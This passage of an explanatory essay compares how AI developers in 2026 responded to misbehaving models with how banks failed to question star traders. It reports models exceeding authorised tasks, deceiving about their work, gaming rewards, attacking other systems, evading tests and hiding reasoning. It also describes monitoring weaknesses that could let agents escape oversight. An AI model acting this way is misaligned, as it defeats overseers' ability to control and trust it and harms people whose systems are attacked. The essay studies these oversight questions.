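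OpenAI cancelled the October release of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed that it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking and was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety. OpenAI had wanted the model to persist longer with difficult work, but a more persistent model may also be slower to accept a restriction.

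The model was due to go into ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and the news came a day before the company's annual developer conference. To use an invented figure, if a new model would bring in an extra $2 billion a year, each month's delay would cost about $167 million. OpenAI was almost certainly giving up more than a bank does when it asks a trader to explain his profits.

### Did the developers do better than the banks?

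Unlike the banks, which rewarded their stars, OpenAI and Anthropic paused valuable work in 2026, and OpenAI cancelled a product because of its own test results. The best evidence that they behaved differently comes from the cases where the model in question had not caused harm. Anthropic discarded the Mythos Preview training in February. OpenAI suspended the long-horizon model before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it.

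The developers' record can also be read less favorably, because the largest pauses came only after models had broken into other people's computers. OpenAI resumed its evaluations after the July outage although one of its teams had seen agents break the rules in May. The later pauses lasted between 11 days and several weeks, which is short for companies trying to correct a fault in how they train their models. Regulators were also watching by the time OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision does not show what the company would have done without that scrutiny.

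Competition makes longer pauses harder. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran its capacity to control the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company weakened that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer stopped alone, others could press ahead. In the same month it discarded the three days of Mythos Preview training. The two decisions are compatible, since a company can lose three days without falling behind its competitors.

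Most of these episodes also began when staff noticed a model's bad behaviour, such as escapes, false statements or unusual network activity, rather than a suspiciously good result. Questioning bad behaviour is easier than what the banks' managers failed to do, which was to question good news. Only the Mythos Preview case clearly involved a developer acting on behaviour that was raising a model's rewards. Developers also choose what to publish, so the record probably leaves out odd results that they noticed, excused and never had to explain.

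Customers soon notice if a model reports work as finished when it isn't, so a developer that sells a cheating model may lose money fairly quickly. This risk gives developers an incentive that Kidder's managers lacked. The incentive is weaker for an internal research model, which has no customers, and for test scores that a company uses in advertising.

### Testing a copy of the star

AI developers can run experiments on a model that a bank cannot run on a trader. Anthropic could return Mythos Preview to an earlier state, and OpenAI could replay its long-horizon model's sessions with new safeguards. Anthropic could also deliberately give a model bad training and compare it with the earlier version. A bank could not send Kerviel back to January 2007 to see whether he would build the same positions again.

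A model is also easier for a manager to question than a star performer. It cannot take offence and join a rival, a risk that made up almost half the cost of asking in the earlier example. A developer can examine a copy while the original keeps working. The remaining costs are computing power, staff time and any delay to the product.

Running many copies of a model makes rare faults easier to find. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, a tester who watches a single run will almost certainly miss it, but 3,000 independent runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Extra runs don't help if the model detects the test and behaves well every time, because they all give the same misleading result. Copying also spreads faults more widely than hiring one dishonest trader, who may work at a bank with hundreds of honest ones, because a developer that releases a flawed model may have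 millions of copies with the same flaw.

OpenAI noted that its model would not necessarily repeat a harmful action in a replay, because the model's behaviour is partly random and the company could not perfectly rebuild the original conditions. Some of the improvement in its replays may therefore have been luck.

Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, which would have been very useful at Kidder. But a model may learn to hide its intentions if training punishes it for what it writes there. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding such training. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that software errors had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the model's reasoning, and it added safeguards to keep this from happening again.

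All of these checks depend on someone being able and willing to carry them out. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.
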